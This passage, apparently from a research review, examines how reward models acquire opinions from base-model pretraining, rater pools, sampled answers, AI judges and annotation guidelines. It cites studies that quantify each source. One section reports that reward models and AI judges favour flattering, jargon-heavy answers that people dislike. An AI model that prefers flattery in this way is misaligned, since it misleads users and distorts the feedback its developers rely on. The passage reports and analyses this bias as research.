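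The formulas suggest that, on questions the comparisons cover well, a reward model should keep less of its base model's leaning than a DPO-trained policy does. When choices are evenly divided, the best fit in DPO is to leave the starting model unchanged, because the implicit reward measures change from that model. The best fit in an ordinary reward model is to give both answers equal scores, whatever the base model favoured. Reward models lack this protection against the base model's leaning on questions the comparisons don't cover.

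### How much of the difference is chance

Christian and colleagues trained one reward model for each combination of base model and data, so some of the gaps could come from random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained from the same instruction-tuned Gemma model on the same preferences. They still differed substantially in how far they scored the accepted answer above the rejected one. A near-zero gap at 106,000 preference pairs is weak evidence that the leaning had gone, because it comes from only two models. The overall pattern is better supported, since it appeared in ten published models and with both sources of data.

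Chance also affects pretraining. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common collection. The researchers then trained five reward models from each copy to compare reward models that shared a pretraining run with those that didn't.

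All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of answers, but they disagreed on answers chosen to score highly. Models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than models from the same run. When two models from different runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue.

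The T5 experiment is clean evidence that the pretrained model matters, because the later training was the same and the pretraining text came from one source. A difference between base models therefore need not reflect anyone's views. Two companies could use the same web pages and still get reward models that rank answers differently. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the split between Llama and Gemma, though, because it appeared across sizes and minor versions. The T5 experiment also didn't test values, so it can't show how large a preference for freedom or love a random seed alone could produce.

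### Persistent effects in other behaviour

Studies of models that write answers have found similar inheritance. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how models balance honesty against kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker privately rates at one star out of five, and the model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to informing the listener, pleasing the listener, and appearing informative or kind.

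They trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of two preference datasets with each of two methods. UltraFeedback emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, while Anthropic's dataset emphasises being helpful and harmless. As expected, UltraFeedback raised the weight on information and Anthropic's data raised the weight on pleasing the listener. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. But on most measures the two models never converged, and Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama after training on either dataset.

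The design may understate the influence of the preference data. The four combinations that used reinforcement learning all took their scores from one existing reward model, ArmoRM, which was trained on parts of both datasets, so changing the dataset didn't change the reward model. Murthy and colleagues also note that an earlier stage of training on the preferred answers may have made the two base models more alike.

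A reward model's preference for words like "family" and "friends" doesn't necessarily mean it favours concern for other people in general. Christian and colleagues found that a Qwen-based reward model strongly favoured such communion words, while Llama-based ones leaned relatively towards agency. Yet Murthy and colleagues found that Qwen was usually blunter than Llama about the cake. Their Qwen model was larger and wrote answers instead of scoring them, which might explain the difference, but the two measures clearly aren't interchangeable.

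In a third experiment, reported in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They used three random seeds for each combination and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by whether a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

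Neither kind of resemblance was strong. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no grouping, the score was 0.10 for pretraining and 0.03 for instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, not just in pretraining text. The pattern did recur in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had trained.

### From favourite words to opinions

Together, these experiments are good evidence that differences between base models persist in the models built on them, but they don't show whose opinions a reward model inherits. Most people value both love and freedom, which aren't opposing stances. A reward model that scores "freedom" slightly higher could favour lower taxes, legal abortion, both or neither.

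Christian and colleagues also compared reward models only with one another, not with any population, so their results don't show whether Llama-based models are closer to Americans or Jordanians, or to men or women. The word lists build on research showing that recommendation letters describe women in more communal terms, but how people describe women may be quite different from what women value. The moral word lists don't show a political leaning either. Liberals tend to put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five concerns more evenly, and each family of reward models ranked one of the two liberal priorities higher.

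The source of the leaning is also uncertain. All the new reward models started from instruction-tuned models, which companies usually train on preferences too, so a leaning that looks inherited from pretraining could have come from the raters that Meta or Google employed. The main evidence against this explanation is the word probabilities of the pretrained-only versions, which come from one model in each family. Starting the reward models from pretrained-only versions would be a more direct test.

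Exchanging base models also reveals only the effects of their differences. If Llama and Gemma both learned a secular outlook from similar web pages, replacing one with the other wouldn't change that outlook, which would wrongly seem to come from something other than pretraining. The two Skywork reward models that Ghate and colleagues tested had different base models, Llama and Qwen, yet both favoured secular replies. Their shared preference could come from pretraining, from similar preference data or from the way the replies were written, and exchanging base models couldn't separate these causes.

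A fairly easy experiment could test whether reward models inherit opinions from pretraining. Christian and colleagues have published the reward models they trained, so a researcher could use each one to score matched replies to survey questions. If the Llama-based and Gemma-based models gave higher scores to the views of different countries or social groups, and the difference shrank as the models were trained on more comparisons, that would be evidence of inherited opinions.

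### A political lean without raters

Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on true and false answers, and the models still mostly favored left-leaning political statements. The researchers started from Pythia models that had only been pretrained, so the lean could not have come from earlier raters. The new training data didn't contain anyone's preferences between political views either, so a reward model can evidently acquire a political lean without raters who share it.

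The most obvious possible source of the reward model's opinions is the text that Pythia was trained on. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open model families and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
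|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, main pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, final pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| OLMo 3 instruction data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, and the gap was widest in the smaller collections used after pretraining. In tests, the labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

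Ceron and colleagues then compared the stances in the text with the models' own answers on eight issues, such as welfare and migration, and found an average correlation of 0.88. This is limited evidence that the text caused the answers, because the stances in the four pretraining collections also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's answers would probably match another model's text almost as well as its own. The comparison therefore shows that models and web text lean the same way on the same issues, but not that different text would have produced a different model.

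Pythia fits the explanation least well. Its correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because it gave many invalid answers. It also slightly supported restrictive migration policies, whereas the reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained from smaller Pythia models scored left-leaning statements on immigration higher. If Pythia's answers are at all meaningful, the truth-trained models didn't simply inherit their political position from pretraining.

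A broader objection is that the lean may arise after pretraining. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that base models had almost no political lean overall, while their instruction-tuned versions were clearly to the left. But base models are poor at answering survey questions, and those that answer almost at random will seem neutral whatever associations they have learned. Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned in the same directions as its later versions.

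Pretraining may also influence the effects of later training. A reward model starts with its base model's associations between ideas, so training on one subject can change its scores on another.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) observed this kind of spread in models that write answers, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and its answers also moved right on criminal justice and the environment. Training it on left-leaning answers instead moved it left. Even training on 100 answers about music, written in the voice of a conservative country fan, raised its average score for hard-right content from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1.

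Showing GPT-4.1 five of the training examples in a prompt, without changing its weights, moved its answers in the same direction, but less. The links between economics, music and politics must therefore have existed before this training. Some may have formed after pretraining, because GPT-4.1 had also been through later training stages. Still, the experiment suggests how training on facts alone might produce a political lean. If true answers tend to read like the work of a scientist, and the pretraining text associates scientists with left-leaning views, rewarding true answers could also raise the scores of left-leaning views. Nobody has shown that this happened in Fulay and colleagues' models.

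Even a lean that comes from the pretraining text depends partly on developers, who choose and filter that text. In OLMo 3, filtering seems to have had little effect on political balance. Its developers used more selective text for the last 10% of pretraining, and the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents fell only from 1.77 to 1.66, though they were selecting for quality, not viewpoint. A direct test would pretrain two models on text with different political balances, then train a reward model from each on the same comparisons. Itzhak and colleagues dismissed pretraining on different text as too expensive for their own study. It is feasible with small models, since Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained 15 models just to vary the random seed.

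## What comes from the raters

When a reward model's opinions look skewed, people usually suspect the raters. The argument has four steps:

1. The raters are unlike the public.
2. Different groups of people prefer different answers.
3. The preference data record those differences.
4. The reward model learns them.

The argument requires both that people prefer different answers and that ordinary preference data record their disagreements on contested questions. There is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the second.

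### Who the raters are

Researchers often publish little about their raters. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 collections of offensive-language data that found detailed information about the raters in only 12. The table compares three open preference datasets, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study that introduced Community Alignment. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

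| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | 473 | 2,215 |

The HH-RLHF raters made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, and the published data don't show which rater made each choice. A pool this small can be lopsided by chance. If a population were evenly divided on a question, a random sample of 115 people could split 59% to 41%.

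Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tried to recruit more widely. They ran separate studies in 33 countries on the recruitment website Prolific and matched their American and British samples to census data. Participants were born in 75 countries, but they were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. They talked to 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so PRISM comes closer than most datasets to recording the raters' own standards. But participants chose their own topics, so two groups' ratings can differ because the groups started different conversations.

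In HH-RLHF and PRISM, only one person rated the answers to each prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each. Their ratings show directly how people split, and the rescaling of reward scores described earlier needs those splits.

### How much groups differ

An unrepresentative pool skews a reward model only where its members choose differently from the people it leaves out. To look for such differences, Pei and Jurgens recruited 1,484 people who matched the American population by sex, age and race. In one of the four language tasks in their dataset, POPQUORN, 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. After adjustment for other traits, Black raters gave scores 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 gave scores 0.31 points higher than people aged 18 to 25 did. Men's and women's scores did not differ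 significantly.

The analysis adjusted for the comment but not for the rater. Each person rated about 50 comments, so a few unusually strict people could shift the average of a small group. The true uncertainty about these gaps is therefore larger than reported.

Pei and Jurgens also compared the new ratings with the comments' original offensiveness scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and only about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, so they infer that the original raters were probably White. Group size might explain the gap just as well. Comments had about nine ratings each, so a typical comment might have six White raters and one Black rater. A single rating is much noisier than an average of six, and given how little the raters agreed overall, the extra noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

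Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adjusted for the individual rater in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men found the answers less toxic than women did. Conservatives found them more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants found them more emotionally aware than White participants did. The reported differences range from 18% to 58%, but they come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they are probably differences in odds, not in the ratings themselves.

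People in the same group also disagreed substantially about toxicity. Agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A rater's group is therefore a poor guide to how that rater will judge a particular answer.

The best evidence about choices between answers, as opposed to ratings of offensiveness and toxicity, is the survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and picked one of four answers. Three were written for the survey. Two of these represented opposite ends of a value dimension, such as traditional and secular, and the third was balanced between them. The fourth answer was a standard one from a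 Llama model.

People varied widely in all five countries, but most were near the balanced point. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers fell in the secular and self-expressive region of the cultural map. Only 41% of people's scores were in that region.

Chance explains some of this contrast. Each person saw roughly seven prompts on each of the two dimensions of the cultural map. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked among the three written answers at random could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The models' scores were averaged over about three times as many prompts, which makes models look more uniform than people. But chance can't explain why all the models were on the same side of the average person.

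### Answers too similar to choose between

Raters can choose only among the answers they see, and developers usually produce these by sampling independently from one or more language models. If the models all lean the same way, their answers will too. A religious rater who would like a chatbot to draw on faith when someone is bereaved may then have only secular answers to choose from, and the data will look as if the rater wanted a secular answer.

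The researchers found that, on average, 15% of sets of four sampled answers contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one expressing survival values. If every answer has the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% implies a chance of about 4% per answer. A rater would then have to read about 22 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one.

The study's remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. The researchers did this by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

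The paper also tests whether this affects what a model can learn. A GPT-4o judge stood in for raters who all held one value, for example by always choosing the more traditional answer. The prompts came from PRISM. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance. This was true even of PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers, fine-tuned models expressed the value more strongly around 70% to 90% of the time.

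In this experiment, then, even a pool of only traditionalists would hardly have made the model more traditional. Using the same judge to pick the answers and grade the results could inflate the win rates, but this applied to every dataset, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. The experiment trained models that write answers, not reward models, but a reward model would have had just as little to learn from the same comparisons.

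Community Alignment uses this sampling method. But answers written to differ may be more extreme than anything a chatbot would normally say, so people's choices among them may be a poor guide to what they want in ordinary use.

### What ordinary preference data teach

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed language models through training to see when they acquired their stances. The test had 550 questions from PRISM on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular intervals, the model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Let $v_t(T)_s$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on topic $T$ at step $t$. The drift between two steps is

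$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

If the probability of supporting immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the drift is 0.15.

Researchers trained pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one of two datasets, both created to teach models to follow instructions rather than to hold views on immigration. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a side. Alpaca contains synthetic examples, and 67% of the relevant ones were supportive. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of a small Llama model's answers by 0.38, most of it in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised support by 0.15.

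The researchers then trained the models further on HH-RLHF, which has human ratings, or UltraFeedback, which has ratings from a language model. They compared three methods: PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows the change in support after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
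|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data change a model's values very little. Most of these figures fit that conclusion, but the changes on climate action under PPO and SimPO are too large to fit it. They are larger than Alpaca's effect on support for immigration.

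They think the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets usually took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone and style. One would expect this if language models wrote both answers and tended to take the same side. The datasets therefore mostly didn't record which political stances the raters would have chosen.

The results of an earlier audit seem consistent with this. For *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF with one of seven values and trained a classifier to label the rest. "Wisdom and knowledge" made up 33.84% of the chosen texts and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and "justice and rights" made up 1.76% of each.

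These near-identical shares are weak evidence, though. Large differences within pairs could cancel out and leave the totals equal. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens, and the chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF share the whole conversation up to the last reply, so in many cases it must have labelled the same words twice. The audit is more useful for showing how rarely some subjects appear in the data. A share of 1.76% is about 3,000 of the 169,352 comparisons.

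### When the answers take opposite sides

To test whether the data or the training methods caused the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with clear differences in stance. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always labeled as preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance rose in the small Llama model trained on WildChat.

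| Winning stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For immigration | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Against immigration | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| For abortion | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Against abortion | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

DPO can change a model's stance when the data contain something to learn. The researchers say DPO moves a model only partway when the winning stance goes against the model's earlier leaning. That fits the figures for immigration but not for abortion, where the model moved slightly further towards opposition.

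PPO's failure to move this model doesn't mean the reward model had learned nothing, because PPO also penalises changes from the starting model. When the starting model had been trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. The model could learn about the winning stance only through the reward model's scores, so the reward model must have scored opposing answers higher. (The study prints identical drifts for Llama and Qwen in this condition, so one set is presumably a mistake.)

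Ali and colleagues ran a similar test with real raters. They fine-tuned seven language models with DPO on ratings from one group at a time, giving each group the same number of ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points out of 100 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' ratings scored higher than those trained on Black raters' ratings by a similar amount, and training on women's ratings produced answers 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's. By comparison, training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 24 points.

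The group that did the rating had a real but small effect. The results don't show that any group got the model it wanted, because GPT-4o mini scored the models' answers. Conservatives and Black participants rated emotional awareness more generously, and a model trained on generous ratings may produce answers that satisfy those raters but that a stricter judge would score lower.

### Seventy against thirty

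Even when the answers do take different sides, a reward model doesn't learn each rater's opinion separately. Suppose 70% of raters always choose answer A and 30% always choose answer B. If $g$ is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss and its slope are

$$L(g) = -0.7 \log \sigma(g) - 0.3 \log\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big), \qquad L'(g) = \sigma(g) - 0.7$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at $\sigma(g) = 0.7$, which gives a gap of 0.85, as in the "Love" and "Freedom" example. The gap would be 2.94 if 95% had chosen A, so the larger minority narrows the gap, but A still scores higher.

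If the same 30% are outvoted on a hundred questions, the reward model will rank the majority's answer higher on all hundred. It normally has no information about who is asking, so it can't score B higher for the people who prefer it. Recruiting a representative pool of raters doesn't solve this, because if the public is also divided 70 to 30, the pool will produce the same gap.

An unrepresentative pool of raters does the most harm on close questions. If the true split is 60 to 40 and the pool splits 70 to 30, the reward gap is 0.85 instead of 0.41, but the ranking is still correct. If the true split is 45 to 55, the same ten-point error ranks the minority view first.

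Developers can also lose the minority's opinion before training starts, by keeping only the majority vote on each pair. If 70% of people prefer A and three raters judge each pair, A wins 78% of the time and the gap grows to 1.29. With eleven raters, A wins 92% of the time and the gap is 2.47. The reward model would then predict that 92% of people prefer A, when only 70% do.

Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement in their toxicity data. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.158 for majority vote and 0.039 for keeping only answers on which all raters agreed. Quantity may explain some of the difference, since keeping every rating leaves about three times as many ratings to train on as keeping one per answer. But averaging the ratings also left one per answer and reduced toxicity by nearly as much, 0.229, so quantity can't be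 the whole explanation.

### Agreement across nine traits

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested whether published reward models agree more with some groups of raters than with others. They turned the PRISM ratings into pairs of answers and checked whether nine reward models ranked each pair as the participant had. The agreement rate of group $s$, written $\alpha(s)$, is the share of its pairs on which the model and the participant agree. The disparity for a trait is the largest difference between any two of its groups:

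$$\Delta = \max_{s,\,s'} \left| \alpha(s) - \alpha(s') \right|$$

This method has an advantage over survey options because people chose between real chatbot answers. The next table gives the disparity for each trait in percentage points.

| Trait | Average of nine models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8 to 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2 to 11.1 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7 to 8.1 |
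| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5 to 8.4 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0 to 5.4 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3 to 5.3 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0 to 7.3 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

Disparities aren't directly comparable across traits. The largest difference among ten religious groups, some of them very small, will usually exceed the largest among three genders even if the reward model treats everyone alike. One model had a disparity of 10.1 points for religion that was not statistically significant, while another had one of 7.3 points for location with a p-value below $10^{-16}$. The tests also treated every pair as independent, although each participant supplied many pairs, so the p-values are too small.

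A reward model can agree less with a group because its members rate less consistently, even if they hold the same opinions as other raters. Suppose the model agrees with careful raters on 70% of pairs. If another group has the same tastes but rates one pair in five at random, perhaps because its members find English hard to read, the model will agree with that group on 66%. The large disparity for English proficiency suggests that there was some random rating. Measuring how consistently each group rates the same answers would show how much.

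Differences between ethnic groups were statistically significant for all nine models. Elle found little agreement among reward models about which ethnic groups they were closest to. Both results can be right, since each model could be closer to some groups than to others without every model being closest to the same ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the disparities come from the uneven supply of raters around the world, but they had no information about who rated the models' training data. Their best evidence that the data had an effect comes from two reward models built on the same base model, Mistral 7B. The disparity for religion was 14.9 in one and 9.9 in the other, so something after pretraining made a difference. It could have been the raters, the prompts, the answers or the training method.

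In a second test, GPT-4o answered controversial questions as a member of each group, and a reward model scored the answers. Non-religious answers scored higher on average than those of any religion, which fits the secular leaning described earlier. Li and colleagues suggest that answers written as someone from Asia scored well because many raters live there. Yet answers written as someone of Asian ethnicity scored below those written as a Black person. Such scores may depend more on how GPT-4o impersonates each group than on the group's opinions.

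### Repairing the disparities

The same study proposes a repair called FaRM. It takes pairs of these impersonated answers that received very different scores and trains the reward model to score them alike:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1) - r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises score gaps between groups. The second keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

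For a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B, the average disparity fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. Its RewardBench scores also fell, from 91.6 to 81.8 on ordinary chat and from 84.9 to 73.9 on difficult chat. These are large losses for a reward model, though Li and colleagues call them a slight compromise.

A reward model could also easily achieve low disparity by giving every answer the same score, but it would then represent no group's opinions. FaRM moves a model partway toward equal scores. Agreement rose for some groups that had been badly served, but it may have fallen for others. Equal scores are appropriate when people are evenly divided between two answers, but if 70% prefer one, equal scores misrepresent the majority and overstate the size of the minority.

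### Preferences that the raters don't share

A reward model can also learn something from its raters' choices that the raters would reject. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork data. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The answers in each pair differed mainly in that feature. For example, they rewrote a plain answer about exercise in medical jargon. Three people judged each pair.

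On average across the five features, people slightly disliked responses with more of a feature (the correlation with winning was −0.12), while the reward models clearly favoured them (+0.36).

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. They probably had other reasons for many of those choices, since a knowledgeable answer may contain both technical terms and better information. When the researchers changed only the jargon, people liked it less than the training data had suggested. The reward models seem to have learned that raters tended to choose answers with jargon, but not why.

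The study's headline finding that models, including LLM judges, differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases needs careful interpretation. When people are evenly split on a pair, the majority among three raters is practically random, and even a perfect reward model would differ from it half the time. If 65% of people prefer a list, a perfect model should score the list higher every time, which can look like an exaggerated preference for lists. These effects less easily explain why the two correlations have opposite signs.

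A learned preference for jargon could also look like an opinion, for example if secular answers in the training data used more technical terms than religious ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the models' reliance on such features by adding training pairs in which the originally preferred answer beat a jargon-filled or vague version of the rejected one. The reward models' rate of contradiction fell by about 7 percentage points, and their RewardBench scores barely dropped. Researchers could try the same with stances by pairing each style equally often with religious and secular answers.

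### Whose opinions an AI rater passes on

When a language model does the rating, the data don't record the choices of any group of people, and the model's preferences can differ from everybody's. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

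An AI rater can also remove all disagreement from the data. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and the AI judge always picks the more popular answer. A will then win every comparison, and the reward model will be trained on data with no sign of the minority. A developer could avoid this by recording the judge's probability that a person prefers A, instead of its verdict. That would restore the reward gap of 0.85, but only if the judge's probabilities match how people divide.

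Another approach is to tell the judge to rate as a member of a particular group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gave judges 11 demographic profiles, including one of a Black woman, and compared their ratings with those of real people. For politeness, the profiles mostly corrected the judges' general tendency to rate too low. Without a profile, judges rated texts at 0.38 on average, against 0.58 for people, and adding one tended to raise their ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which that group differed from the average person, about as many as would be expected by chance. For offensiveness, the more a profile raised a judge's ratings, the worse they matched the group's.

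More detail doesn't reliably help either. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), listing all of a rater's attributes made every model agree substantially less with human raters in one test. In another, adding the rater's age lowered a Gemma model's agreement from 0.248 to 0.152. Age was relevant, since it was the most useful attribute for a conventional classifier, but the Gemma model couldn't use it properly.

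Using judges from several companies may add little variety. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) treats each language model as an extra rater in content moderation and looks at which human raters are closest to it. Models from Meta and Alibaba showed a similar mismatch with people at sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters. The study attributes this to the tasks or to overlapping pretraining text. If so, averaging several models' verdicts would preserve the leaning they share.

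In UltraFeedback, the AI rater scored answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. None of these criteria determines whether an answer should favour more immigration or less, so the rater's own leanings could influence its scores on such questions.

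## What comes from the people who write the instructions

The people who write the instructions can influence a reward model without judging any of the answer pairs in the preference data. They choose the criteria, and the choice of UltraFeedback's four criteria affected every rating in that dataset. They also decide which criterion takes priority, supply worked examples, hire raters who agree with them, and settle the cases that raters find hard.

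### InstructGPT and its researchers' preferences

Ouyang and colleagues used all of these methods for InstructGPT and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and so indirectly to OpenAI's.

The researchers wanted answers to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When raters labelled the training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a rater gives answer A 6 out of 7 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and gives answer B 4 and 6. The rater would prefer A under the first instruction and B under the second, without changing their mind about either answer.

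The instructions for the final evaluation also included examples. In one, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and a good answer rejects the premise. In borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Most people don't expect a customer assistant to take sides on abortion, so this standard may favour neutral replies whatever the raters believe.

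To choose the raters, the researchers labelled some sensitive texts and ranked some answers themselves, then checked how often each candidate agreed with them. They set a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on both tasks. They also graded answers the candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, looking for a score of at least 6 out of 7, and asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. A candidate with unusual views about what is offensive would have been less likely to pass. After hiring, the researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

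The screening seems to have made little difference on ordinary prompts. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without screening, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by similar margins. But only about 8% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinions, and about 1% asked for a moral judgment, so the two groups could have disagreed sharply on those without changing the overall figures much.

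### Anthropic's looser approach

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic collected the comparisons in HH-RLHF. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They didn't select raters for agreement, and later found that raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Many of these raters might have failed OpenAI's screening, though the tasks were different.

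Anthropic selected raters for their writing. Early on, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data, and the researchers kept those whose conversations with the model were the most sophisticated and varied. Selecting people for their writing can also favor those with more education, and therefore the opinions more common among them. Of the 28 selected raters who answered a survey, 18% had no degree, compared with 35% of the 115 other raters, but the group was small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

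The researchers also guided the raters' judgments. They told the raters that lying isn't helpful and gave them annotated examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat, and the assistant passes on advice from "my son Cody". The researchers marked this as dishonest because an AI has no son. They also discussed hard cases with the selected raters on Slack, where one message suggested asking the model who it was and encouraging it to admit to being an AI.

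Instructions like these can affect answers on subjects they don't cover. When asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, one trained model replied that it was just an AI assistant and had no political or social opinions. Rewarding models for saying that they are AIs may have encouraged this kind of reply, but the comparisons in which raters tried to provoke harmful answers could explain it equally well.

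### A more recent set of guidelines

Developers now often give raters far more detailed instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines for a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, for which over 6,400 people rated more than 40,000 samples. Raters had to consider overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They could use length and complexity only to break ties, and if two answers still seemed equal, they were to slightly prefer the shorter one.

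In a worked example, a user asks about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while the other names England but gets the date and city right. Raters should prefer the first answer because the user mainly wanted to know who won.

No criterion mentions politics or religion, but one rule could easily affect how replies on both are rated. When a question has no definite answer, raters should generally prefer the reply that acknowledges this. The rule would favour a balanced reply about whether abortion is wrong over one that takes a side, even if every rater held a firm view.

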